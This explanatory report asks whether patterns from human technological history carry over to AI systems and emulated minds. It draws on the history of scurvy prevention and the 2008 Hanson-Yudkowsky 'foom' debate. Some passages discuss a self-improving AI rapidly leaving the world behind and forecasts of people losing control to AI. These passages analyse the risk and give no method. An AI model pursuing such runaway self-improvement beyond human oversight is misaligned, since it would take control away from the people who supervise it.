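# Whether patterns of human technological development will carry over to artificial minds

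## What patterns does the history of human technology show?

Historians and economists commonly divide technological development into three stages. Invention is finding a new method. Innovation turns that method into something people can use, such as a product, a procedure or a standing order. Diffusion is its spread through a society. Years can separate one stage from the next, and a method invented quickly may spread very slowly.

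Until recently only humans did any of this, but two other kinds of mind could take over part of the work. AI agents, which already exist, are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and sometimes other agents. An emulation, or em, would be a working software copy of a particular human brain that thinks as that person does, but nobody has made one. This report uses "artificial mind" for any AI system or emulation when the difference between the two does not matter.

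People who forecast what artificial minds will do rely heavily on the past. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute over whether advanced AI will transform society is fundamentally more about the history of technological change than about the software. One of their main examples is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who reads that history as a succession of S-shaped curves, each steeper than the one before, and projects from it that human and machine intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s. The history of individual inventions looks much less smooth.

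### Five patterns

Five things recur in that record often enough to deserve names:

- Slowness: years or decades pass between the first sign that a method works and its general use.
- Error: inventors advance largely by trial and error, and some of the errors last for generations.
- Institutional friction: rules, approvals, conflicting interests and organisational habit cause delay or loss, as when factory owners bought electric motors and kept buildings laid out for steam.
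- Lock-in: a design persists because leaving it costs too much, or needs too many people to move at once. The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example. Lock-in is one form of path dependence, in which a later outcome depends on early events that need not have gone as they did.
- Miscommunication: people lose or garble knowledge as they pass it on.

Slowness differs somewhat from the other four patterns because they all produce it. A pattern carries over to artificial minds if its causes are still present when those minds develop technology, so predicting whether it will requires finding those causes in actual cases. The prevention of scurvy is a useful case because the effort lasted centuries, naval hospitals kept figures, and eating fruit was enough to cure the disease.

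### The prevention of scurvy

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, which the human body cannot make and must get from food. The gums swell and darken, the teeth loosen, old wounds ache, and eventually the patient dies. Sailors who lived for months on salt meat and biscuit suffered worst. *The Conquest of Scurvy* (Lloyd, 1963) reports that 1,955 men sailed with Commodore Anson's squadron in 1740 and 1,051 of them died, nearly all from scurvy.

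Some people already knew that lemon juice worked against scurvy. *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (Chick, 1953) describes four English ships that left for the East in 1600. Scurvy killed 105 men on three of them, while the crew of the fourth, who had a daily ration of lemon juice, stayed well. In 1617 the East India Company's surgeon John Woodall recommended lemon juice in print, yet captains kept sailing without it. Gavi's *Groundhog Day on the high seas* quotes the literary scholar Jonathan Lamb, who describes cures that sailors repeatedly lost or discredited and then found again.

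On 20 May 1747, aboard HMS Salisbury, the naval surgeon James Lind began what is now the best-known comparison of scurvy treatments. He chose twelve patients whose cases were as alike as he could find, lodged them together and gave them a common diet. He then split them into pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. One pair drank a quart of cider a day. Four others took elixir of vitriol (sulphuric acid with wine and spices), vinegar, half a pint of sea water, or a paste of garlic, mustard and resins. The last pair ate two oranges and a lemon daily until the fruit ran out after six days. By then one was fit for duty and the other was well enough to nurse the rest. Lloyd's retelling is inaccurate. It dates the trial to 1746 and says most of the other patients died, whereas Lind's own text, as Chick quotes it, gives 1747 and mentions no deaths.

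Lind published his treatise on scurvy in 1753, and it had very little effect, partly because of the book itself. Milne and Chalmers point out that the trial fills only four of its pages. *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002) argues that the result looks decisive to modern readers, who know about vitamins, but did not to Lind, who thought scurvy was a disease of faulty digestion and remained baffled by it. Fresh fruit would not keep at sea, so he recommended a concentrate, the "rob", made by heating the juice for hours in a bath of nearly boiling water. The heat destroyed the vitamin C, and surgeons who tried the rob reported no benefit.

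In 1754 the navy's Sick and Hurt Board turned down a proposal to supply fruit juice. Lloyd calls the whole delay criminal and blames physicians who preferred theory to experiment. The medical historian Ulrich Tröhler, in a commentary for the James Lind Library, judges the Board less harshly, at least for the first thirty years, because it had many proposals about scurvy and no good way to choose among them. Lemon juice was already a familiar remedy, and Lind had recommended it alongside vegetables that probably did nothing. Later, at the naval hospital at Haslar, he gave 130 patients an infusion of malt for a fortnight and described it in terms that a colleague could easily have taken for approval.

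Malt had a better advocate in Captain James Cook, who lost almost nobody to scurvy on his long voyages and credited malt and fresh vegetables. But Cook ran clean ships with small crews and took on fresh food wherever he landed, and the U.S. Naval Institute observes that his men would have stayed healthy whichever preventive he tested. In 1776 he wrote to Sir John Pringle, president of the Royal Society, that he had no great opinion of the rob (concentrated citrus juice) and that its price would limit its use. The naturalist Joseph Banks, who sailed with Cook, noticed his first symptoms near Cape Horn and cured himself with bottled lemon juice, but his journal wasn't published until 1896.

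The Admiralty finally adopted lemon juice because of a mixture of statistics, luck and rank. Surgeons in the American War of Independence counted cases ship by ship. A ship or squadron supplied with lemon juice then reached Madras free of scurvy (Chick dates this to 1794 and gives 23 weeks at sea, Tröhler 1793 and 19 weeks). Gilbert Blane, a well-connected physician who had become a commissioner on the Board, used the voyage to secure general issue of the juice in 1795. An essay on the site Idle Words (2010) dates the order covering all ships on foreign service to 1799. Brian Vale, as summarised in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, gives more credit to admirals in the field than to Lind, and attributes some of the delay to a shortage of citrus juice. The juice greatly reduced scurvy. Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780, and two between 1806 and 1810.

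Merchant sailors waited much longer. An early law required juice on merchant ships, but according to Lloyd the owners issued adulterated juice or none, and effective rules came only in 1867.

By then the navy had already begun to lose the cure for scurvy. Around 1860 it switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, which were cheaper and grew on British plantations. People had long used "lime juice" to mean the juice of either fruit. In *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer*, Gillespie was asking the navy in the 1780s for the preserved juice of "limes or lemons" as though either would do, and he judged a captured Dutch cargo of lime juice little inferior to fresh. Doctors also thought the acid cured scurvy, and limes are more acidic. In *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918), Chick and her colleagues reported animal tests in which fresh lime juice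 was about a quarter as potent as lemon juice and preserved lime juice was useless. The navy's juice had stood in open tanks and passed through copper pipes, and air and copper both destroy the vitamin.

For years nobody noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages and few crews went without fresh food long enough to fall ill. Polar explorers still did. In 1875 George Nares took two ships towards the North Pole with plenty of lime juice, and by the end of the first winter his men had severe scurvy. An Admiralty inquiry found no satisfactory explanation, although the navy's own files contained one. An Arctic crew of 1850 that carried lemon juice had stayed nearly free of the disease for two years. A researcher connected the two expeditions about forty years after Nares's voyage.

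Doctors, meanwhile, concluded that tainted food caused scurvy. On an expedition to Franz Josef Land in the 1890s, the men who ate fresh bear meat stayed healthy, while the men on the ship, who ate tinned and salted meat, got scurvy despite a daily dose of lime juice. Fresh meat contains enough vitamin C to protect people, but nobody knew then that vitamin C existed. Frederick Jackson and Vaughan Harley proposed the tainted-food explanation and tested it on monkeys. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900) describes their experiment. Monkeys that ate meat from newly opened tins stayed well. Monkeys that ate meat from tins left standing until it smelled sour fell ill, and a daily apple or banana only made the illness milder. The article raised the possibility that lime juice was "a mere fetich". That suspicion was correct about the navy's lime juice, but the tainted-food theory was wrong, and Robert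 Scott went to the Antarctic believing it.

On Scott's first expedition, the doctors inspected every tin of food, but scurvy still broke out. Fresh seal meat cured it. On his second expedition, Scott fed the base camp seal meat, then set off for the Pole with biscuit, pemmican (dried meat and fat), butter, sugar, tea and cocoa, a ration with no vitamin C. Chick had little doubt that Scott and his companions had scurvy when they died. Medical opinion about the disease was confused. *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* (Guly, 2011) lists lack of fruit and vegetables, poison in tinned food, dirt and damp, and acid in the blood among the explanations of the time.

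The solution came from an inquiry into "ship beriberi", an illness among Norwegian sailors that the government had asked Axel Holst to investigate. In 1907 he and Theodor Frølich reported that guinea pigs fed only grain developed a disease very like scurvy, and that fresh cabbage or fruit juice prevented it. Guinea pigs, like humans, cannot make vitamin C. Researchers could now rank foods by the dose that protected an animal, instead of waiting for an outbreak at sea. Albert Szent-Györgyi extracted the substance as a sugar-like crystal, and *Vitamin C fortification* recounts that Charles King and William Waugh obtained it from lemon juice. Guly dates general acceptance of the vitamin explanation to about 1920, though some people rejected it until chemists isolated the vitamin in 1932.

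### Causes in the mind, in the group and in the world

A pattern can have three kinds of causes. Some lie in individual cognition, meaning what a person can remember, notice or infer, and how readily they give up a belief. Others lie in relations among agents, including rank, price, trust, law and shared words. The rest lie in the problem and its physical setting, and would affect any mind that worked on the problem. In the case of scurvy, the causes divide roughly as follows.

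| Delay | Pattern | In the mind | In the group | In the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial to general naval issue, 1747–1795 | Error, institutional friction | Theories of digestion and putrefaction; trust in Cook's malt | Lind's low standing; cost; Banks's unpublished journal | Heat ruins the juice; lemons are scarce |
| Navy to merchant ships, 1795–1867 | Institutional friction | Little | Owners paid for the juice and sailors got the benefit | Little |
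| Weak lime juice in use, about 1860 to 1918 | Miscommunication, some lock-in | Belief that acid cures | One name for two fruits; colonial supply; unread files | Symptoms take months; fast ships hide the failure |
| Tainted-food theory, 1890s to about 1920 | Error | A fashionable germ theory stretched to fit | Expert advice passed on from one expedition to the next | Fresh meat protects; few animals get scurvy |

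Lock-in is the weakest entry. Law and habit did keep the lime ration going after people had begun to doubt it, but the navy could have gone back to lemons with a new contract. It mostly failed to do so because it did not know that anything was wrong, and that kind of ignorance can be mistaken for lock-in.

Poor reasoning also explains less of the delay in adopting lemon juice than the popular story suggests. Hemilä's *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy* includes a table of mistaken theories that eminent people held after 1747. Some of these came from bad reasoning, but many were fair readings of misleading evidence. A sharper thinker who knew only of Cook's voyages, the failed rob and Jackson's monkeys might well have rejected lemon juice too. Lloyd's complaint is stronger for the 1780s, when the Admiralty resisted surgeons' counts from whole fleets.

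Most rows have entries in more than one column, which matters for any prediction about other minds. In the first delay, for example, if Lind had been a royal physician and the Board had followed his advice in 1754, it would have put the boiled concentrate on its ships. Sailors would have gone on dying, and the Board would have had good grounds to conclude that lemons did not work. Removing only the institutional obstacle would probably have gained very little, and might have set the cure back. If vitamin C had instead survived boiling, the concentrate would have worked, but malt would still have been cheaper and Pringle would still have favoured it.

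Removing a delay saves its full length if the delays happen one after another, but if they run at the same time, the longest determines the total. For example, if a board needs two years to approve a remedy and the trial voyage needs three, and both start on the same day, instant approval saves no time. An artificial mind that lacked some human weakness would speed things up only where that weakness was the cause of the overall delay.

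### Which histories people remember

Choosing scurvy as an example introduces a bias. Writers retell its history because the delay was so long and the cure so simple, and they have less reason to write about a method that worked, spread within months and caused no trouble. Even Lind's fame largely came later. The James Lind Library's *The strange disappearances of James Lind* finds an apparent gap in citations of him between 1792 and 1890.

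Anaesthesia spread much faster. On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon operated on the man's neck. News of it had to travel by ship, yet a little over nine weeks later, on 21 December, Robert Liston amputated a leg under ether in London. Ether was cheap and easy to get, it worked within minutes in front of an audience, and it spared surgeons from cutting into struggling patients. Lemon juice had none of these advantages. Sailors who took it simply stayed well, as they would have for months without it. The minds and professions involved were much the same, so human psychology on its own cannot explain why ether spread so much faster than lemon juice, which took half a century to be adopted throughout one navy.

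Even ether, the fast case, includes a slow one. Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, had operated under ether in 1842 but did not publish until 1849. Had Morton never given his demonstration, ether might now appear in histories as another cure that people ignored, or, if Long had never published, it might not appear under his name at all. Methods that died with their inventors leave few traces, and the well-known examples of both delay and success come from what survived. To estimate how slow invention usually is, a historian would need a list of inventions compiled without regard to how each one turned out.

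## Can the record of human inventors predict what other minds would do?

Even a complete record of inventions would cover only what people have done. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog how far such a record can guide forecasts of AI. Their immediate subject was "foom", a very fast rise in one AI's abilities as it improves itself, which would leave the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their posts and their comments on each other's posts.

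Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that long-term trends were only suggestive. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent, and understood Yudkowsky to put it at over 10 per cent. He attributed this gap to their methods. Hanson relied on theories that economists had developed from studying growth and innovation, while Yudkowsky relied on his own ideas about how minds search for solutions, because he thought an AI that redesigns itself would have no close precedent.

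### Why Engelbart's team did not pull ahead

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. People use tools to make tools, and sometimes improving one kind makes it easier to improve another, which then helps to improve the first. Tools in such a loop can get better very quickly for a while. UberTool plans to find an unusually good loop and keep the results to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, no more than three such bursts of improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

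The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed a set of computer tools to help people think, then led a skilled team that worked on the idea for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing in one demonstration. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and his team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a good tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

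Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have taken over the world, but gave a different reason in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". A writer with a word processor still has to think of something to say. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of writing work spent struggling with a typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent would turn out to be 2 per cent. His team also got most of its technology from outside. If it produced only 1 per cent of the progress it used, a 50 per cent rise in its own productivity would speed up that progress by half a per cent.

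Yudkowsky illustrated the same problem with an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. When it optimises its own code, the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster. It uses the time saved to look for more improvements, but each round gains only a fifth as much as the one before, so the total goes from 20 to 24 to 24.8 per cent and never passes 25. He called the ratio between one round of gains and the next *k*, a letter he took from nuclear physics. The gains shrink towards zero if *k* is below one, while each round leads to a larger one if *k* is above one.

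Having a loop does not guarantee a high *k*. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program made of rules of thumb that it could rewrite, including the rules for rewriting rules. It became champion at the war game Traveller, but then its improvements stopped leading to new ones, even with Lenat's help.

Hanson asked why only changes to a mind should count as recursive. For example, cheaper transport lets firms specialise, including the firms that improve transport. Dozens of factors in an economy develop together, with several such loops among them. In his view, the combined result is usually ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

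Engelbart's team may have failed to pull ahead of the world because it was small and depended on everyone else's progress, or because its tools left its members' brains unchanged. It also ran out of money, so its end is little evidence of how far the tools could have taken it. The case is good evidence that a small group of people is unlikely to pull ahead by making tools for itself. It is weaker evidence about AI, because an AI's software is the part that thinks, and a better version might come up with better ideas as well as record them faster.

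### Hanson's case for tested theories

In "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson gave a more general reason to rely on the human record. Theories are easy to invent, so people need to test them on subjects they already know well. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said yes, but advised them to test the markets first on questions with many similar forecasts over a short period. He wanted theories about AI to be tested in the same way. No one can check a theory invented to explain a single unprecedented event until that event happens.

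Yudkowsky challenged this rule by asking which theory, tested only on life before humans, would have predicted what human intelligence went on to do. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. His rule can therefore leave a forecaster with nothing useful to say about an unprecedented event, though that does not make an untested theory any more reliable.

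Hanson also denied that he was arguing by analogy. He said that any description leaves things out, and a good one keeps what matters for its purpose. A hammer's length and the mass of its head matter for how hard it hits, while its length and conductivity matter for whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm. Hanson thought growth economics kept what mattered about machine minds, since it deals with systems whose capacity depends mainly on their knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that choosing what to keep already requires some idea of the causes. Hanson had listed volume and mass as what matters when carrying a hammer in a tool kit, but he had forgotten shape. A thin ten-foot pin could have little volume and mass and still not fit in the kit.

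In "Are AIs *Homo Economicus*?", Hanson responded to the worry that economic models assume too much humanity by noting that the usual complaint is that they assume too little. Unless they have a reason to be more realistic, economists assume that people are identical, live forever, have stable desires, know everything and make no mental mistakes. To a first approximation, the agents in a model could therefore be either humans or AIs. A modeller can add differences where they matter. For example, AIs could copy themselves, keep backups and run at different speeds, and they might trade parts of their minds or open them to inspection to show that they are honest.

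This argument works well for patterns that follow from incentives alone. An economist who knew no psychology could have predicted that merchant shipowners would skimp on their sailors' citrus juice, and software agents facing the same costs and benefits might well do the same.

A model that leaves out forgetfulness, pride and limited attention can't show how much of a historical delay those traits caused. Growth economists also measure growth rates in economies of real people, so a forecaster who takes a model's structure from ideal agents and its rates from human history tacitly assumes that human flaws did not affect those rates.

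Yudkowsky objected that the models left out an AI's ability to enlarge or redesign its mind. Hanson replied that economists routinely model product improvement, and that improving part of a mind counts as improving a product. He said their debate had been about how easily anyone could improve such parts.

### Several laws that fit the same history

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate, which the debate took to be every eighteen months. In "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky asked what the doubling depends on. It might depend on calendar time, on how much thinking the researchers have done, or on investment in factories and research, which has grown even faster than the chips have improved, so that each doubling costs more than the last. The historical record can't distinguish these possibilities because human brains ran at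 the same speed throughout. They give different forecasts only when something changes the researchers.

Yudkowsky found the same weakness in growth economics. One well-known approach assumes that people make new ideas by combining old ones, perhaps three at a time. A hundred ideas then give 161,700 possible combinations, far more than anyone can explore, so progress depends on how many people are exploring them. He pointed out that any theory with more ideas than people to exploit them would fit the data equally well. No one has tested any further prediction that depends on ideas being combinations of older ones.

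Even a trend that holds can lead to a wrong prediction. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec extended the growth of computing power to estimate when computers would match the human brain, and he expected human-level AI at about that time. His hardware forecast was roughly right, and by 2008 the largest computers had exceeded it. But he had wrongly guessed that such hardware would be enough for human-level AI, which still had not arrived.

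In the comments, Yudkowsky turned his objection into a thought experiment. If by 1970 computers could have run a researcher with human abilities at human speed, would chips have kept improving on the same schedule as in the real world? He asked Hanson which tested theory the answer came from.

Hanson cited his own paper on economic growth with machine workers, which used a standard model in which productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky objected that the paper's workers became cheaper over time but never thought faster. Hanson explained that economists' simplest models combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into a single measure of labour. Yudkowsky thought that was a mistake for research, because a hundred times as many people can't do what the original group could do in a hundred times as long. Hanson then allowed that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed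 separately. This concession was significant because it meant economists could not use the tested theory to answer the question without an untested addition.

Yudkowsky worked out the simplest version in "Sustained Strong Recursion". Let *t* be calendar time, *y* the working time that the researchers have experienced, and *s* the speed of their computers, in units that keep the formulas short. For human researchers, working time and calendar time are the same, so steady doubling means s = e^t. If progress really depends on working time, the law is s = e^y. When the researchers run on their own chips, *s* is also the rate at which they gain working time, so:

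dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

Here *C* is a constant that depends on the starting point, and *y* goes to infinity as *t* approaches *C*. Roughly, the first doubling takes eighteen months, the second nine, and the third four and a half, so infinitely many doublings would fit into three years.

No real computer could do this, and Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic. He meant it to show that the same historical curve can have very different consequences once the researchers change. If chip design got stuck for what the researchers experienced as ten years, much less time would pass on the calendar.

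He also assumed that robots and sensors would speed up along with the thinking, and his conclusion depends heavily on that. If a chemical process takes six weeks however fast the researchers think, progress again depends partly on calendar time, and the doublings stop getting shorter once waiting takes up most of the time. The thought experiment is a strong argument against extending Moore's Law unchanged to researchers who run on chips, but it doesn't establish how fast they would work.

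### When a trend survives a change in its cause

Yudkowsky suggested finding out what drives a trend by changing one thing and seeing how much the trend moves. He guessed that if someone in 2008 had given Intel's engineers computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could copy the design, the doubling time for chips would have fallen from eighteen months to seventeen. Hanson noted that the chip expert Jed Harris seemed to disagree. Engineers who themselves ran on chips would be affected far more, because moving to chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast.

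A trend can therefore continue after the people behind it are replaced if they did not set its pace, or if their replacements work at the same pace. It can also continue for a while by luck, as the British navy's low rate of scurvy did after the switch from lemons to limes. Anyone who extended that trend to the Arctic expedition of 1875, or who reasoned from the belief that acid cured scurvy, would have wrongly expected a healthy crew. The cause of the low rate had changed since the switch, and nobody had properly tested whether acid was the cure.

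During the debate, Yudkowsky could not readily think of a historical case in which the two methods had given opposite answers, but he described one in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, the physicist Enrico Fermi had his team draw a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, a few inches at a time. After each pull the neutron level rose and then levelled off. An onlooker going by the chart would have expected the same after the last pull, but Fermi said beforehand that this time the level would keep climbing. The last pull raised *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in the pile led to, to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later. Yudkowsky used the case to introduce *k* and said he was not arguing by analogy.

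Fermi's causal model made a better prediction than the trend did, but physicists had tested that model in smaller experiments, and Hanson asks for this kind of testing. As Yudkowsky acknowledged, nobody has a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a mind.

Yudkowsky then showed how people can defend very different values of *k* for self-improving AI. World output has grown roughly exponentially for decades while clever people reinvested in research, which suggests a *k* slightly above one. He attributed this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. A computer scientist might expect a *k* below one, because on many problems each further gain of the same size takes exponentially more computing. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve only a little more than one copy.

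Yudkowsky favoured a *k* well above one, citing evidence from human evolution. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become drastically harder to produce. And the people who invented farming, science and computers could not use what they gained to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. If an AI could make comparable improvements to itself, economic history would be a record of growth without what may be the most important feedback loop.

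Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down a formula for the returns on invested thought and state which formulas the historical record rules out. This is a sensible standard, but his own evidence from human evolution does not clearly meet it, because natural selection produced the human brain while engineers would be improving an AI, and the difficulty of further improvement need not rise in the same way. Robin Hanson had already objected in 2008 that the fourfold difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains was far from enough to show that evolution had avoided diminishing returns.

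Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to separating the causes of slow progress in an exchange under Hanson's post "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans". The post compared forecasts of foom to business plans in which sales stay flat and then shoot upwards. Investors would be right to doubt a founder who said that half the possible models of demand lead to billions in profit, because very few million-dollar investments have ever earned billions. Yudkowsky answered that human economies lose much of the return on extra effort through poor incentives, the difficulty of running large organisations, regulation and tax. These losses, he wrote, "would not plausibly carry over to a single mind". Hanson replied that people also take the easiest gains first, which leaves harder ones for later.

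Yudkowsky and Hanson can both be right, because they were describing different causes. The losses on Yudkowsky's list come from relations among agents, and a mind working alone would escape most of them. The easy gains Hanson described run out because of the problem itself, so any mind would find later gains harder, though a more capable mind might still make them faster. Yudkowsky's point also depends on there being a "single mind". Thousands of AI agents working for a company would still have to divide up tasks and check results, and the company would still have to obey the law.

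The same distinction helps with choosing a comparison class, the set of past events that a forecaster treats as similar to a future one. Hanson used animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which had brought faster growth. From these he projected that the next jump would produce an economy that doubles every week to month, though he gave a 25 to 50 percent chance that the series would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky thought farming and industry set too low a standard and preferred the origin of life and the origin of human minds. Hanson asked why anyone should accept that choice. Neither set is large enough to support much of a statistical argument, and a forecaster cannot determine from growth rates which events belong in it.

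Comparing two cases is more reliable when the same cause operates in both. Guinea pigs were useful for studying scurvy because they, like humans, need vitamin C in their food, whereas experiments on most other animals would have been misleading. Human laboratories are likewise a good comparison for AI when a delay comes from a slow chemical reaction, but a poor one when it comes from a professor's pride. No single comparison class will work for all five patterns in the history of technology.

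Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises forecasts in which people gradually lose control to AI, because they extend current trends and leave out any serious resistance. The 2008 thought experiment leaves it out too, since nobody in it reads the forecast and decides to slow the work down. Jedlička looks to past technologies for mechanisms that might recur, without assuming that AI will repeat any particular case. These include lock-in, political mobilisation and self-fulfilling predictions, as when a bank fails because its customers expected it to. The mechanisms are a useful correction, but listing them does not show how strong each one is, so forecasters have more futures to consider and little help in choosing among them.

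### How the predictions turned out

In 2023 a reader reviewed the debate and its sequels and scored the predictions that could be checked by then. Hanson scored somewhat better, but other readers disputed several of the verdicts.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Ahead in 2023 | Objection or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would Cyc, Lenat's database of hand-entered facts, lead to capable AI? | Promising | Almost no chance | Yudkowsky | Cyc still had paying customers |
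| Would emulations come before other AI? | Slightly more likely | Less likely | Yudkowsky, narrowly | Both gave very wide ranges of dates |
| Could AI systems share what they learn? | Yes, as designs converge | Very hard | Hanson | Merging two models usually requires shared early training, and developers mostly retrain from scratch |
| Would improvements spread between projects? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson | Depends on what developers publish |
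| Would hardware matter more than clever algorithms? | Hardware and accumulated knowledge | Algorithms | Hanson | Today's methods might have achieved a lot on the machines of 2008 |

Yudkowsky suspected that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human one. His claim was about what a good enough designer could build, so the huge computers of later AI projects do not strictly refute it, though they would have surprised anyone whose plans relied on it.

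Other questions had no clear winner. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying a single human game, which fits Yudkowsky's low opinion of accumulated human knowledge. But large language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's view. One critic of the scoring thought Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc should count against him much more heavily, since it implied that general learning from data would not work. When readers still disagree about what a prediction meant after the event, its score depends a good deal on who assigns it.

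Hanson and Yudkowsky reached their correct predictions in different ways. Hanson expected AI designs to converge because earlier technologies had done so. Inventors tried steam-powered cars and many other arrangements before settling on what later seemed obvious. AI researchers did much the same when most of them adopted neural networks, and then mostly one type, the transformer, so Hanson was right to reason from the human record in this case. Yudkowsky rejected Cyc by asking how it worked. He proposed replacing all its English words with random labels to see what it could still do, and he expected very little. This causal argument led him to the right answer, while Hanson, who trusted an experienced researcher's judgement, got it wrong.

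Almost all these predictions, however, were about what human researchers would do. People chose the transformer, bought the hardware and gave up on hand-entered facts. Hanson's better score is therefore evidence that the history of human technology can predict later human technology. It is only weak evidence on Yudkowsky's question of what happens when the researchers aren't human.

In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky described an AI that uses huge amounts of hardware and improves fairly smoothly, perhaps as far as average human ability, because its programmers keep improving it. He thought this unlikely and wrote that it would count against him to some degree. He ruled out a similar AI that continued smoothly past the level of a very smart human without setting off an intelligence explosion. Development up to October 2026 looks a good deal like the path he thought unlikely.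 Human researchers with enormous computers have made most of the improvements, several companies have stayed fairly close to one another, and no single system has left the rest of the world behind. Hanson's expectation of broad, shared progress has been more accurate so far.

Some evidence also supports Yudkowsky. He doubted that anyone could build an AI that did advanced research in one field but could not learn other jobs, and the leading systems can each write, program and do mathematics. They have also begun to do some of the work of developing their successors, so the feedback he described now exists, although people are still involved. Engelbart's tools never did any of the inventing, so his career becomes a less useful precedent each year.

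## How do AI systems and emulated minds differ from human inventors?

Artificial minds would differ from human inventors mostly because they are software. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy, pause, store or change a program, which nobody can do to a person. Several writers considered what might follow from this, some long before AI systems did any research. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) surveys the possible benefits of better hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and freedom from human bias. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten advantages in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. More recently, Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) describes imagined companies staffed entirely by AI, and *From AGI to ASI*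 (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) names six advantages that grow with computing power.

The lists overlap heavily, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because they all rest on the same facts about software. Patel was only 25 per cent sure of his picture and said it did not cover emulations. Sotala warned that most of the advantages depend on how easily anyone can modify a mind, a question he left open.

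| Difference | Pattern it bears on | AI systems in 2026 | Emulations, if they existed | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slowness | Much faster than people at reading, writing and some long jobs | As fast as the hardware allowed | Years of research in days |
| Copying with skills intact | Slowness, miscommunication | Routine | Possible by definition | Copies of whole successful teams |
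| Backup and absence of death | Miscommunication, lock-in | Owners can store any version | The copy could outlive the person | Experts available for centuries |
| Adjustable numbers | Slowness, institutional friction | Chips and money set the limit | Same limit, probably with more computing per mind | More artificial minds than people |
| Editing and retraining | Error, lock-in | Retraining works but can damage other skills | Crude changes, such as imitating a drug | Minds that redesign themselves |
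| Inspection of internal states | Error, miscommunication | Developers can read every number but understand only some of them | Much the same problem, with simulated neurons | Minds that can prove they are honest |
| Merging or sharing what was learned | Miscommunication | Shared notes; pooled training | Speech and writing | Hourly exchange of memories |
| Breadth of knowledge | Error, miscommunication | Wider than any one person's | The same as the original person's | Discoveries that join distant fields |

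### Speed and numbers

Bostrom compared a neuron, which fires at most about 200 times a second, with a processor that performs two billion steps a second. The ratio is ten million to one, but it is a poor measure of the speed of thought, because a brain has billions of neurons working at once and an AI system needs a huge number of processor steps to produce one word. Bostrom concluded more narrowly that anything a brain does in under a second can involve no more than about a hundred steps in sequence, so people are slow at tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Sotala calculated that a mind even 10 per cent faster than its rivals would gain more than a month on them every year.

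Among other recent cases, Genewein and colleagues cite the translation of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. The job suited AI well because the original program already worked, so programmers could check the new version against it. An inventor usually has no working version to compare with.

A company can also run as many copies of a system as its hardware allows and stop them when the work is done. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing that Sotala quotes, shows how far this would shorten a project. If *n* workers can share a fraction *f* of the work, and one of them has to do the rest alone, the project goes faster by a factor of:

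1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If nine-tenths of a research project can be divided among copies of an AI system or emulated mind, a thousand copies would finish about 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of copies could finish ten times as fast. Extra copies are often more useful for trying more things at once than for finishing one thing sooner. A hundred copies of James Lind could have tested a hundred remedies for scurvy at once, given enough patients, but the patients would have taken just as long to recover.

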